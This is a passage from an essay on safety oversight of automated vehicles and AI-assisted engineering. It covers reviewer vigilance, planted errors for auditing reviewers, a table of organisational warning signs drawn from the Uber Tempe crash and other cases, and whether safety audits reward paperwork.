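AI tools are improving quickly, so doubts about their quality may soon be out of date, but reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 drafts is in much the same position as Uber's operator on her 73rd lap. Companies can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known ones in some drafts. If reviewers find only six of ten, they are probably missing a good share of the real errors too. The team must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the drafts.

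Checks may also lack independence. If the same model writes and checks a hazard analysis, it may overlook the same hazard twice, just as two networks trained on the same images can miss the same sign. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld add that engineers who only review AI output may gradually lose the experience they need to review it well. A company could have its engineers do some analyses without AI and compare their results with the tool's.

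### Warning signs

Technical indicators, such as the share of late detections, measure the car's performance. The signs below concern the organisation and can appear while the car still performs well.

| Warning sign | Record that shows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue reviews | Dates of safety-case reviews beside release dates | Safety cases that cannot keep up with updates, in the Chalmers study |
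| Waived tests | Release log with the reason, signature and expiry date of each waiver | Drug tests that Uber required but seldom carried out |
| Unanswered field reports | Number and age of open reports | San Francisco's calls to Waymo in June 2025, six months before the power cut |
| Lost independence of testers | Reporting lines, budgets, and releases that went ahead against a tester's advice | Uber's head of operations as safety manager |
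| Protections removed for convenience | Change log, with a risk assessment for each removal | Uber's second operator and the Volvo's braking |
| Checks without a record | Log of all checks, including those that found nothing | Uber's operator videos |
| Analysis after the event | Creation dates of hazard analyses and of the code they cover | Programming before hazard analysis, in the Chalmers study |
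| Procedures that staff abandon | Reports from drills and real incidents | Cruise's incident procedure |
| Worn-out test data | Number of candidates scored on each test set, and its age | The 600 foggy approaches |

A single late review means little, since people fall ill and projects slip, but a trend is more informative. If a team waived one test over ten releases and then four over the ten before an important launch, somebody should ask what changed. Backlogs also grow faster than they seem to. A team that receives 50 field reports a week and closes 45 will have 260 still open after a year.

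The figures should go to a senior manager who is not responsible for the release date but has the power to delay it. Without that power, the figures would only document the decline. Making a second waiver for the same test harder to get than the first also helps. The team might approve the first waiver itself but need a signature from outside the project for the second, so that repeated shortcuts get more attention.

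A lack of waivers or staff reports is an ambiguous sign. Having no waivers could mean that the team runs every test, or that it no longer records the ones it skips. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee report a problem and ask for testing to stop. If such a system receives no reports for a year, an auditor should talk to test drivers and labellers in private before concluding that they have no concerns.

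### Do audits reward paperwork?

Many engineers object that audits measure how well a company writes documents. Participants in the Chalmers study likewise distinguished complying with a standard from making a car safe, and said that without committed managers, a safety culture exists only on paper. Writing documents also takes time that engineers could spend testing the car.

The Tempe investigation offers some support for this view. The NTSB criticised Uber because operators had not individually signed a separate policy on phones. But trainers went over the phone rule with operators in their first week, and a signature would probably not have stopped someone from watching television at the wheel, whereas regular checks of the videos might have. An audit that counted signatures could have given Uber a better mark without making the road safer.

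Making safety documents voluntary has not worked well either. By late 2019, 16 developers had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety report, while 62 held permits to test automated cars in California. The reports varied widely in detail, and the agency published no evaluation of them. To write a risk assessment for removing the second operator, somebody at Uber would at least have had to list the remaining protections.

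The objection will matter more if regulators adopt the AI management system that the Netherlands proposed, under which model updates would not need re-approval. Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. For example, a log that the test computer writes during each run is better evidence than a statement that the run took place. Authorities can also run confirmatory tests on the product itself, which the guidance on the UN rules covers. For the stop-sign network, an auditor could pick an old release at random and ask the team to repeat its fog test that afternoon with the stored network and recordings. This would show whether the team can still find the recordings and whether the result matches the one in the safety case, which documentation alone cannot show.
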